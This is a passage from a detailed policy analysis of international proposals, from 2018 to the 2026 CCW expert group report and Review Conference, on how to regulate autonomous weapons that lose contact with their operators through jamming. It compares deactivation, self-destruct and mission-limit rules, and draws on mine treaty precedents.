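By 2023, governments had proposed several ways for the CCW to deal with weapons that lose contact with their operators. China wanted to ban weapons that are impossible to stop. Several Latin American states wanted a person to be able to switch autonomous weapons off, and France and Germany wanted human approval for major changes to a weapon's mission. A group led by the United States suggested built-in measures such as self-destruction. Jamming can block a recall command but not a self-destruct timer, which works without a communications link.

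Many of the proposals drew on 11 Guiding Principles that the CCW's parties endorsed in 2019. The GGE had affirmed ten of them in 2018 and later added one on "human-machine interaction", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Under the added principle, this interaction "may take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life. A government can therefore argue that careful design and planning are enough, and that operators don't need to be able to contact the weapon in flight. Another principle is that states should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing when they develop or acquire these weapons. It doesn't mention jamming, and none of the 11 mentions recall, deactivation or self-destruction.

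The GGE's 2018 report touches on stopping a weapon. It says human responsibility "could extend to intervention in the operation of a weapon" if IHL makes that necessary, but only "to the extent possible or feasible". Intervention may be neither possible nor feasible when the enemy jams the link. *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), by Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, reprints the passage in an annex.

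### Banning weapons that nobody can stop

In April 2018, China gave the GGE a paper that listed the characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. One was "impossibility for termination", meaning that "once started there is no way to terminate the device", as quoted by Lawfare. A few days later, China's delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a CCW protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), the protocol would have banned the use of these weapons but not their development or production.

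China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used the characteristics to define "unacceptable" weapons. Such a weapon is impossible to terminate, carries a lethal payload, operates without human control throughout its task, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. China suggested that states could ban weapons with all five characteristics through a legal instrument like the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers.

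This ban would clearly not cover the jammed drone in the illustration. Its operator could stop it for the first 20 minutes, it has a time limit, it attacks only military vehicles, and nothing suggests that it learns in flight. Even a weapon with no link at all would fall outside the ban if it could tell a tank from a bus. Few armed forces would want a weapon that kills regardless of its target, so the ban would do little to restrict them.

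China's standard for "acceptable" weapons is much stricter. These weapons must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them "at any time". Read literally, this requires an unbroken link, so a fire-and-forget missile with no link would never qualify. The Case B drone stops being acceptable at minute 20, but it is not "unacceptable" either, and China did not explain what should happen to weapons in neither category. China also let each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, taking into account "the confrontation on the modern battlefields". A government could cite that phrase to excuse interruptions caused by jamming.

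### Giving a person the power to intervene

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked states for binding rules that prohibit certain autonomous weapons and strictly regulate all others. Its May 2021 position called for human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation" for the weapons that remain legal. In a working paper, Argentina and 22 other states (2022) used the same phrase as an example of the limits that the GGE could agree on, and left the legal form of those limits open.

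The word "timely" requires a working link whenever somebody needs to step in, but not a constant one. In Case A, a family drives up beside the target at minute 24. If the drone strikes at minute 25, the operator has one minute to call it off, and a link that comes back at minute 30 is too late. Nobody can know in advance when the operator will need to step in, so a planner who takes "timely" seriously would have to keep the link up for most of the flight or send the drone somewhere families are unlikely to go.

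Chile and Mexico's *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022) comes closest to requiring a permanent link. Under this draft treaty, operators would have to "allow for constant human supervision" and be able to interrupt and deactivate the weapon while it is operating. Nobody can supervise a drone without a link, so on a plain reading the Case B drone would not meet the supervision requirement from minute 20. The draft doesn't specify what the drone must do then. Operators would also have to verify that "auto-deactivation features operate as intended", which suggests that Chile and Mexico expected some weapons to shut themselves down, but the draft doesn't require every weapon to have such a feature.

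The draft is also too broad. It covers all weapons with "autonomous functionalities", which could include homing missiles that many armies have used for decades without supervising them in flight. States that own such missiles would be unlikely to accept the rule without an exception. One for short flights might be reasonable, since little can change in the 20 seconds before a missile hits.

*Draft Protocol VI* (2022), proposed by Argentina and ten other states, would have added a binding protocol to the CCW. It defines "meaningful human control" to include operators' ability to "deactivate, terminate, or abort" a weapon's operation. States would have to take measures to retain this control throughout the life of any weapon with autonomy, "including by remote or controlled deactivation". Remote deactivation needs a communications link, but the draft leaves "controlled deactivation" undefined,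 so a state could argue that this covers a drone that shuts itself down on a schedule its commander has set.

The draft protocol's prohibition is weaker than its definition suggests. It bans autonomous weapons that are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control "and" whose use does not comply with IHL or the dictates of public conscience. If both conditions must apply, a state could build a drone to attack when jammed and defend it by showing that the drone can distinguish soldiers from civilians. The sponsors may have meant either condition to suffice, but the text doesn't make that clear. The draft does let the parties add and regularly update an annex of technical provisions, which would be a sensible place for a rule on how long a weapon may operate without a signal.

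A related paper, *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) by Argentina and nine other delegations, places a weapon outside meaningful human control if its operator relies on it to select and attack targets that nobody identified before activation. By that standard, the Case B drone would lack meaningful human control from launch, even with a working link, and jamming would only remove the chance to correct it.

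In a 2023 working paper for the CCW, Austria proposed a more precise test, under which those who authorise a weapon's use must be able to "readjust, interrupt or deactivate" it if continuing would take it outside the context for which they made their legal judgments. Suppose a drone is being jammed when a column of refugees enters its assigned square 30 minutes into the mission. The commander approved the mission on the assumption that the area was nearly empty, so someone should now be able to stop the drone, but the jamming prevents this. Austria also wanted limits on duration, area and the number of engagements, which would make such changes less likely. A five-minute mission over open sea might satisfy the test without a communications link, because the context is unlikely to change.

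Russia accepted human control but rejected a treaty. Russia's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) argues that direct operation is not the only effective form of control, and that limits on tasks, targets, duration and area could make autonomous weapons more predictable. The Case B drone has such limits, so Russia could regard it as under control after minute 20. Russia told the UN only in 2024 that control systems should allow an operator or a higher-level system to deactivate a weapon.

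Anand and Puscas (2023) compare ten proposals in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute. They write that Russia's 2022 definition of such weapons does not extend to unmanned aerial vehicles or existing highly automated systems. It also leaves out "ordnance", a word that could cover loitering munitions. Under this definition, the weapons most likely to lose their links in combat might be outside the discussion.

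### Requiring human approval for changes to the mission

In September 2021, France and Germany proposed that people should approve any "substantial modification" of a weapon's mission. Anand and Puscas describe their outline as a framework for states to carry out through national measures. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) included the same idea in a joint working paper. GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) also lists Italy as a sponsor of that paper.

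Under the joint paper's "two-tier approach", states would commit to outlaw weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", and to regulate other weapons with autonomy. The jammed drone would be regulated rather than outlawed, because a commander sent it out with limits on its time, area and targets. While a weapon is in use, the regulations call for human approval for substantial changes to the mission, "communication links", and the ability to deactivate the weapon when necessary, "unless technically not feasible".

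The paper does not make clear what it requires of the communication links. Semicolons separate the three items, so the natural reading is that a weapon should have a link. Anand and Puscas instead take the passage to mean that people must approve substantial changes to the mission or the links. On their reading, a drone would need permission to switch to another radio channel but would not be required to have a radio.

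The feasibility exception is a bigger problem. It might apply only to deactivation or to all three items, and the paper doesn't specify when to judge what is feasible. If feasibility depends on conditions during the flight, the exception covers every jammed weapon, since its operator can't deactivate it. If it depends on the design, the exception is much narrower, because engineers can give almost any drone a timer that switches off its weapons. Judging feasibility by the design makes more sense, because the exception would otherwise remove the safeguard when people need it most.

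A weapon can obey the rule on mission changes without a link by staying within its existing mission. In Case C, that would mean stopping at minute 60, but a government could argue that a five-minute overrun is not "substantial". The American requirement to stop or obtain operator input has no such qualification. Neither does Chile and Mexico's draft, under which a weapon must not be "able to change mission parameters without human validation".

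In Cases A and B, the drone can attack without changing its mission. A commander could also approve a change before launch, for example by ordering the drone to search a 20 km square instead of a 10 km one if it loses contact. A person would have approved the change, but without seeing what was in the larger square at the time.

### Building in a way to stop

The United States and five allies preferred measures that a state could build into a weapon. Their *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022) suggests limiting a weapon's duration, area and scale of operation, for example by adding "self-destruct, self-deactivation, or self-neutralization mechanisms". The document is expressly non-binding. It offers these measures to reduce unintended engagements, which would not include an attack that a drone makes under jamming as its commander planned.

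The six states put similar wording into their draft articles in 2023. The articles are laid out like a treaty, but under the last one they create no legal obligation. Developers "should" give "consideration" to features such as self-destruction, so a company that considered a self-destruct device and rejected it would have complied. A firmer sentence allows states to develop autonomous weapons only if their effects can be anticipated and controlled as the law on protecting civilians requires. A strict reviewer could cite it to require a short time limit for a drone meant to fly near a town.

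Neither document requires a working link or asks that an operator be able to deactivate a weapon. The draft articles mention "monitoring the operation of the weapon system", but only as a precaution that commanders may find feasible. The United States did not propose its own requirement to stop or obtain operator input, so American forces were under a clearer duty to stop than their government was proposing for other countries.

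Amended Protocol II, the CCW's 1996 rules on mines and booby traps, defines the three mechanisms, which the six states did not define. A self-destruction mechanism automatically destroys the munition. A self-neutralization mechanism makes the munition inoperable without destroying it. A munition self-deactivates when a component it needs, such as a battery, irreversibly runs out.

Self-destruction keeps a drone's wreck from the enemy, but in mid-air it scatters fragments over anyone below. Self-neutralization could disable the warhead and let the drone land, though the enemy might recover it. Self-deactivation can be crude, since a drone falls when its battery runs out. If the fuze has its own power supply, the warhead may still be live when it hits the ground.

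Each mechanism also needs a trigger, such as the end of the mission, reaching the edge of the permitted area or a set period without a signal. The six states' documents don't specify one. If the drone in Case B destroys itself at minute 60, it can still spend 40 minutes attacking vehicles that no operator has seen. A trigger based on lost signal would stop it much sooner, but would also let the enemy destroy the drone by jamming it.

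Self-destruction and recall make up for each other's weaknesses. A self-destruct timer still works under jamming, but it can't respond if a family arrives beside the target, which takes an operator with a working link. The Roadmap reflected this by listing the same three mechanisms alongside procedures for operators to deactivate functions, but only as measures that states "may" use. A later draft by the GGE on LAWS put "and/or" between the two remedies, which would let a state choose only one.

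### Two treaties on mines

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 is the closest precedent for a treaty rule on link loss. It forbids states from laying unanchored automatic contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". These mines drift with the current and explode against any ship they hit, military or civilian. The crew could not recall them by radio, so "control" probably meant staying close enough to watch them or warn other ships.

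A mine could comply without detecting a loss of control. A timer that made the mine harmless an hour after release would always meet the deadline, because the operator could not lose control before release. The same article requires anchored contact mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes to become harmless when they miss.

The convention had large gaps. It applied only if every country in the war was a party, and states that didn't yet have suitable mines merely had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible".

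Amended Protocol II sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines dropped from aircraft or delivered by artillery, rockets or similar means. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, and no more than 0.1% of activated mines may still work as mines after 120 days. If 10% fail to self-destruct, the backup can therefore fail in no more than 1% of those.

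The protocol is less strict about scattered anti-vehicle mines. It requires them to have a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no percentages. The European paper on autonomous weapons contains a similar exception.

### What carries over to a drone

The Hague rule's most useful idea is that losing control starts a countdown. Many drones already treat their link as lost after a set time without a signal, and a similar rule could require them to stop attacking at that point. The countdown would work without a link, but the drone would have to verify each signal that restarted it.

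The hour would be too long for the drone in the illustration, which loses its link at minute 20. An hour from then would end at minute 80, well after the mission was due to finish. The drone could also travel much farther in that time than a mine. A mine drifting at two knots covers less than 4 km in an hour, but a drone flying at 100 km/h could cross its 10 km square ten times.

The rules on torpedoes and anchored mines also suit drones. A drone that loses the vehicle its operator selected is like a torpedo that has missed, and a similar rule would stop it from looking for another target. A drone that strays out of its assigned square is like a mine that has broken its mooring, and a rule based on that precedent would make it harmless at the boundary even if it had time left.

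The 30-day and 120-day periods do not suit the Case B drone, because they deal with mines that go on killing long after the fighting has moved elsewhere. The drone could attack for its remaining 40 minutes and crash well within both deadlines. The deadlines would be more relevant to its unexploded warhead, which could lie in a field for months.

Amended Protocol II shows that states can agree on a measurable failure rate and require an independent backup. A rule for drones might allow no more than one in 1,000 to continue attacking after its time limit. To show this with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. That many tests would be practical for a timer on a test bench but expensive for whole drones in flight. The result would also be less certain than for a mine, because a mine's battery runs down regardless of what the enemy does, whereas an enemy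 can look for interference that the drone's testers never tried.

Neither treaty addresses how a weapon selects its targets, which is the hardest part of the problem. A contact mine explodes when something touches it and isn't expected to distinguish a troopship from a ferry. A drone searches for targets and classifies what it finds, so it can make mistakes that a mine cannot, but it can also spare people whom a mine would kill. A time limit reduces the number of targeting decisions the drone makes after losing contact but doesn't make those decisions more accurate.

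Supporters of a ban can draw a different lesson from mines. A separate 1997 treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines for its parties, including mines that meet the limits in Amended Protocol II. Many governments evidently concluded that a reliable self-destruct device did not make the weapon acceptable.

### What the GGE made of the proposals by 2023

The table compares the main proposals by legal form and by whether they depend on a working link.

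| Proposal | Remedy | Legal form | Does it demand a working link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 | Ban weapons with five traits, including no way to terminate them | Possible treaty ban, with national measures for other weapons | Not to escape the ban, but an "acceptable" weapon needs one on a literal reading |
| Chile and Mexico, 2022 | Constant supervision and power to deactivate | Treaty | Yes, on a plain reading |
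| Argentina and ten other states, 2022 | Power to deactivate, terminate or abort | CCW protocol | Probably, unless "controlled deactivation" can be automatic |
| Argentina and 22 other states, 2022 | Timely intervention and deactivation | Left open | Whenever someone needs to intervene |
| Russia, 2021 | Human control in forms that each state chooses | No new treaty | No |
| Seven European states, 2022 | Human approval for substantial mission changes, and deactivation where feasible | Commitments that states carry out nationally | Unclear, because of the wording on links and the exception for feasibility |
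| US-led group, 2022 and 2023 | Limits on time and area, and self-destruction or similar mechanisms | Non-binding | No |

Supporters of a treaty and the US-led group disagreed more about legal force than about technology. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the negotiations, the American delegation argued in the 2022 talks that no other proposal was as "progressive" as its own, because the others concerned future work. France supported the American proposal and thought states could adopt a code of conduct that year. The Philippines, which had co-sponsored the Roadmap, replied that the American approach lacked consensus and that the Roadmap also included work for 2022.

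In its 2022 report, the GGE listed options including a treaty, a non-binding instrument and no further legal measures, without choosing one. Both camps had more support in 2023. UNODA lists Poland as a new sponsor of the US-led draft articles, and all 11 sponsors of Draft Protocol VI submitted another paper, joined by Colombia, Palestine and Peru.

In May 2023, the GGE agreed on a report that called on states to limit the types of targets these weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations, and to train their operators. The ICRC (2023) described the result as non-binding prohibitions and limitations that could form the basis for new rules, but wanted more specific and practical ones. Reaching Critical Will was harsher, pointing out that phrases such as "when necessary, states should" turned commitments into suggestions. The Case B drone already had limits on its targets, time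 and area when it took off, so those limits would not have made it stop when it lost its link.

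## What the CCW expert group agreed in 2026 on control and deactivation

The text that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 calls for "control and human judgment" over autonomous weapons. It does not appear to require that a weapon have a working link to its operator, or that it stop attacking when the link fails. A draft of December 2025 had two clauses that were more relevant to a jammed drone, one on deactivation and one against weapons changing their own missions. The mission clause was removed in the last hours before adoption. It is less certain what happened to the deactivation clause, because none of the delegations that described the adopted report the following week mentioned it.

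### The drafts of 2024 and 2025

The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed the rolling text in 2024 as a synthesis of states' proposals. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version dated 26 November 2024 and a revision dated 12 May 2025. According to Digital Watch's summary, the 2024 wording would have barred weapons that lack context-appropriate human judgement and control. As in British policy, "context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary with the situation, so a jammed drone might be acceptable in one place but not in another.

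The chair asked delegations in March and May 2025 whether direct control is necessary (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The answer determines much of what the text could require when a weapon loses contact with its operator, as it does under the allies' national policies.

In September 2025, before the group had agreed on control and deactivation, Brazil told it on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

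The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS stated that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to keep the use of these weapons lawful. It then gave an open-ended list of measures through which states "should" ensure that control. Three of them directly concern link loss.

One was to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake "autonomously". These limits still apply under jamming. The commander in the illustration has set the first three but not the number of engagements. This makes no difference for a munition that destroys itself on impact, but a drone with four missiles could attack four vehicles after losing its link. If its software has mistaken farm lorries for army trucks, a limit of one engagement would prevent it from repeating the error.

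Another measure was to ensure that a weapon could not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The last phrase would cover a drone that finds no trucks and gradually broadens what it classifies as a truck. A drone without a link could comply by keeping to the parameters it had at launch, as under the similar European proposal of 2022.

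Under the draft's measure on deactivation, states should ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.

### What "and/or" allowed

The words "and/or" in the December draft let a state choose either remedy or both. A drone beyond the reach of a deactivation command could still comply through a built-in mechanism, so the draft did not require a permanent link. If the draft had used only "and", every weapon would have needed both remedies, and a missile with a reliable self-destruct timer but no radio receiver might have failed the test.

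A state could also rely on a radio command alone and leave out the built-in mechanism. If the enemy then jammed the drone, compliance would depend on whether "can be deactivated" refers to the drone's design or its condition at that moment. The word "timely" favours its condition at that moment, since deactivating the drone after the attack would be of little use. On that reading, a state that expects jamming would need the built-in mechanism as well.

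The clause also didn't specify who or what should do the deactivating, so a drone that switched off its own weapons after three minutes without a signal would arguably satisfy even the first half of the clause. Like the earlier American-led proposals, the draft set no trigger for the built-in mechanism, so in Case B a timer that disabled the drone at minute 60 would have been enough.

### "Should", "must" and "shall"

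The December draft introduced all these measures with "should", which made them recommendations. It used firmer language for existing IHL rules, such as the prohibition on attacking civilians. It also provided that states "must" take the prohibitions, requirements and measures into account in the design, development and use of these weapons. A developer would therefore have had to consider a deactivation mechanism but could have decided against one.

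In den Bosch said on 3 September 2026 that some delegations would not accept "shall" in one paragraph because it implied treaty language, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). But "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. The chair removed the paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing and related matters, and left it for possible future negotiations.

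Any rule on link loss has the same problem. No general rule of IHL expressly requires a drone to have an off switch or a self-destruct timer, so saying that drones "must" have either would look like new law. States that refused to create new law could accept "should" at most.

Even "must" has limited force in this text. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the group hours before the adoption that it understood the word to reflect existing obligations, which apply to each state only as far as that state has accepted them. It added that accepting the wording did not mean accepting the rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on protecting civilians. The United States had made a milder version of Türkiye's point the day before, asking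 that the text separate correctly stated legal principles from everything else.

### What changed between July and September 2026

On 7 July the chair circulated a draft final report that listed the measures on control in paragraph 36(a) to (d). ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes these as practical guidance and urges states not to lose "the current level of detail". It doesn't quote the measures, but it proposes inserting a rule on targets directly after (b). This suggests the four measures were still in their December order, with the limits on targets and duration at (b) and deactivation at (d).

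The July draft had already omitted another December measure, which restricted these weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter. The ICRC wanted to restore a narrower version, limited to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. Its reasoning is especially relevant to a weapon out of contact. A tank remains a military object for the whole flight, but a civilian bus that carries soldiers may be a lawful target for a while and can return to purely civilian use before the strike. An operator with a link could update the drone, but a jammed drone would still have the old information.

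On 3 September, In den Bosch introduced a revised draft. The measure on mission changes now referred to "material" modifications, because he considered words such as "substantially" too ambiguous. "Material" is probably not much clearer. Another measure stayed close to the group's 2023 report, which suggests it was the one on limits. His summary of the changes did not mention deactivation.

Switzerland called the revised draft a "possible landing zone" and warned against diluting it further. Canada was willing to accept it as it stood, while Russia wanted more changes. The group discussed the paragraphs on control in an informal session that evening, so the transcripts of the formal meetings don't show what each delegation wanted.

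The clause on mission changes was still in the text on the afternoon of 4 September, when Türkiye stated that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a human had already authorised, including self-protection and navigation. Under that reading, a jammed drone could change its route to avoid a missile without new human approval. The chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice that allows business to be finished after a deadline, and called the delegations back for 7.30 that evening. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) dates the end of the meeting to the early hours of 5 September, although the official date of adoption is the 4th.

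By then the clause had been removed. The following week, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference, France listed limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters among the elements missing from the adopted report, according to a United Nations transcript. Norway also regretted the loss of a requirement for humans to authorise material changes to missions and targets, and explained that some measures had not matured in time. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but does not link either of them to this clause.

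The table compares the December draft with what delegations reported about the adopted text.

| Measure | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits on duration, area, targets and number of engagements** | States should set them. | Probably kept in some form. Norway referred to "some measures" on control, and nobody listed the limits as lost. |
| **No significant change to the mission without human intervention** | States should ensure this. | Dropped, according to France and Norway. |
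| **Timely deactivation and/or a built-in mechanism** | States should ensure one or both. | Unconfirmed. No delegation reported it as kept or lost. |
| **Human judgement and control** | Needed to comply with international law, in a "context-appropriate" form. | Kept as "control and human judgment", needed to comply with the law that applies in armed conflict. |

The deactivation clause may have survived, but the evidence is mixed. France and Norway co-sponsored a 2022 paper that called for deactivation where feasible, so they might have mentioned the clause's removal, though Norway offered its list only as examples. The ICRC complained that the report recalls general principles and lacks "specific operational guidance", and Panama regretted the absence of measures on applying control in practice. These complaints would make more sense if the clause had been removed.

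The adopted text is very unlikely to require a permanent link. If the clause survived with "and/or", a built-in mechanism is enough. If the clause was dropped, the text lost its most direct provision on stopping a weapon. A stricter version, with "and" instead of "and/or", would have needed the consent of states that had resisted such a rule for years.

### What "control" means in the adopted text

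The order of "judgement" and "control" changed during 2026. The December draft referred to "human judgement and control", in which "human" naturally applies to both nouns. After the adoption, the United States, Brazil, Norway and the ICRC all referred to "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" applies only to "judgment", so a government could argue that software enforcing a time limit counts as control, provided that a person used judgment when setting the limit.

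At least one delegation saw a risk in weakening the idea of human control. According to a United Nations transcript, it argued during the final session that the concept is needed to decide who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon violates IHL. The adopted report partly addresses that concern by affirming, as the ICRC described it, that accountability for decisions about these weapons cannot pass to a machine. The commander who launched the drone in Case B therefore can't blame its software, but holding the commander accountable does not give anyone the means to stop the drone.

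Türkiye gave the clearest answer to the chair's 2025 question, stating that the text does not require constant direct human control. Its understanding doesn't bind other states, but Italy, which wanted a more ambitious text, also described the agreed control as something people exercise "directly or indirectly". If indirect control is enough, a weapon does not fail the text's control requirement merely because it loses contact with its operator.

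The delegations that spoke at the September preparatory meeting did not mention jamming or lost communications. The closest statement came from Maat for Peace, a non-governmental organisation, which called on states to add a requirement that humans keep the ability to intervene immediately and disable a weapon.

One part of the adopted text seems to cover link loss indirectly. In den Bosch told the meeting that the text's measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects "in different circumstances". Jamming is an obvious circumstance to include, so a commander should be able to find out before launch whether a drone will fly home or keep attacking if its link is jammed. The December draft went slightly further, calling on states to ensure that the use and effects "are understood". The chair softened this because it is difficult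 to guarantee that somebody has understood something.

### Which weapons the text covers

Before the adoption, In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that its characterisation of a lethal autonomous weapon system depends on what a system "is capable of" doing. The group had considered proposals to base it on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them.

On the chair's understanding, a drone that can find and attack vehicles unaided is a LAWS even if the army keeps that function switched off. That understanding is broader in one respect than the American exemption from senior review, which depends on how the developer intends a weapon to function.

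The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets" in terms that closely match the 2023 American definition. A category of targets does not count as a specific group if the weapon itself chooses among them, so a commander can't avoid the text by "selecting" every military vehicle in a 10 km square.

Colombia wants future work to rest on both the report and the chair's explanation, and Ireland also cited the explanation as part of the agreed basis. Other states may give it less weight. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the legal blog EJIL:Talk!, has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?" The question is fair because the definition needed a separate statement to explain it.

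### Cases A, B and C under the adopted text

In Case A, the operator selected a particular vehicle before the jamming began. The drone is still a LAWS on the chair's understanding, because it could have chosen a target itself. The operator's decision is a clear example of human judgment, and nothing delegations reported about the text requires anyone to be able to cancel the attack afterwards. The text therefore does not prohibit the drone from finishing its attack. If a family drives up beside the vehicle, IHL determines whether the attack is still lawful, and the text restates IHL without adding a duty to stay in contact.

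Case B is harder because the drone picks vehicles from a category and no operator sees them. Türkiye could argue that the commander exercised control by fixing the area, the hour and the type of target. A stricter government could reply that 40 minutes of unsupervised attacks in inhabited countryside is too long for those limits to ensure compliance with IHL. Both arguments fit the phrase "control and human judgment", and the text does not appear to contain a time limit or other figure that would decide between them.

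The December draft would have given the stricter government a better argument. It prohibited using these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. If the commander did not know who would drive through the square during the hour, a critic could have argued that the drone's effects could not be anticipated. Brazil reported that the final version did not go as far as recognising this prohibition. Brazil regards the prohibition as part of existing law, and on that view its absence from the report would not make such attacks lawful, but critics have no agreed sentence to cite.

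In Case C, the drone is still pursuing a target at minute 65. The December draft had a clause on weapons that extend their own missions without human intervention, and whether it covered this drone would have depended only on whether five minutes was significant. The adopted text has no such clause. If the limits on duration survived, the drone has exceeded one of them, but those limits were only recommendations in December, and there is no sign that they became stronger. The American requirement to stop or obtain operator input covers this case much more clearly.

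### What the main military powers and the ICRC wanted next

The United States called the paragraphs on control "critical advances", but it wanted more work on how existing IHL applies and on when states should review modified weapons. Such reviews could matter for link loss because a software update can change what a drone does when jammed. The United States also asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These exchanges could let governments compare how their weapons respond to jamming, though few are likely to reveal settings that an enemy could exploit.

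Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that autonomous weapons have great advantages and can reduce the harm their use causes. It accepted a new mandate but wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

India called the agreed elements a "strong and carefully balanced foundation" and preferred further deliberations to immediate treaty negotiations. It warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research, and noted that states face different security conditions. That last argument has some merit here, because a country whose enemy jams heavily loses more from a rule requiring drones to stop when they lose contact.

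China gave the shortest of these statements, welcoming the report and hoping that states would agree on a mutually acceptable mandate. It did not repeat its 2022 position that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon "at any time". Read literally, that position is stricter than anything known to be in the adopted text.

The ICRC wanted a binding protocol. It called the lack of operational guidance a "missed opportunity", but considered the report and the group's earlier work a sufficient basis for negotiations. It also wanted states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons could cover drones whose behaviour under jamming nobody had tested. Neither ban would rule out the Case B drone just for being out of contact, since it attacks vehicles and its developers may have tested it thoroughly.

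### The November 2026 Review Conference

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Human Rights Watch reported that 76 states backed them by September 2026, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Halfway through the Review Conference in November, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

Supporters wanted the conference to order negotiations on a new protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting. At the September meeting, Brazil called a simple extension of the old mandate unacceptable, and Panama proposed cutting the group's meetings to five days if states extended the mandate unchanged.

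Singapore had shared the hope for binding rules but argued that a premature treaty would achieve little if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. This objection is serious for weapons that lose contact with their operators, because the armies most likely to field drones that fight under jamming belong to governments that resist a treaty. Supporters of a treaty could answer that ten years of talks including those governments had not produced a rule on lost contact either. Norway and Switzerland were open to combining binding rules with non-binding guidance. That approach might suit jammed weapons, since a treaty could require a commander to set limits while guidelines dealt with technical details such as how long a weapon should wait for a signal.

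The conference ended early on 21 November after overnight talks. The parties failed to agree on treaty negotiations and settled on a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. Bot Mutiny attributes the failure to Russian objections. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, relays a Swissinfo report that the United States also opposed treaty negotiations.

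Stop Killer Robots called the result the lowest common denominator, while the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward. Both views are reasonable. The earlier group had a mandate only to formulate elements of an instrument, but the new one can draft the instrument itself. France and Norway can now try to restore the clause on mission changes, and any state can propose a rule on deactivation or lost communications.

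The drafting will continue until 2028, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The parties left it to the expert group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Because the group works by consensus, a state that opposed treaty negotiations in November can also block a recommendation to make the instrument binding.

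## Legal duties and military costs of stopping when contact is lost

While the CCW talks continue, existing international humanitarian law (IHL) determines whether an army may launch a weapon that it might be unable to call back. The most relevant rule, Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, requires an attacker to call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't a military one, or that the strike would do excessive harm to civilians relative to the expected military benefit. According to the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2023), nobody disputes that autonomous weapons must comply with IHL, but how some of its rules apply to these weapons remains unclear or disputed.

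### What the duty demands of an operator without a link

In Case A, a family drives up beside the target at minute 24, four minutes after the enemy jams the drone. If the downlink has failed, the operator never sees the family, so nothing "becomes apparent" to the operator. If only the uplink has failed, the operator sees the family but can't call off the attack.

When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack extends only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so, according to the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the customary version of the rule has much the same effect because it requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to cancel. An operator who has lost contact with a drone therefore probably doesn't break the rule by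 failing to stop it. It is less clear whether the commander broke the law earlier by launching a weapon that might become impossible to stop.

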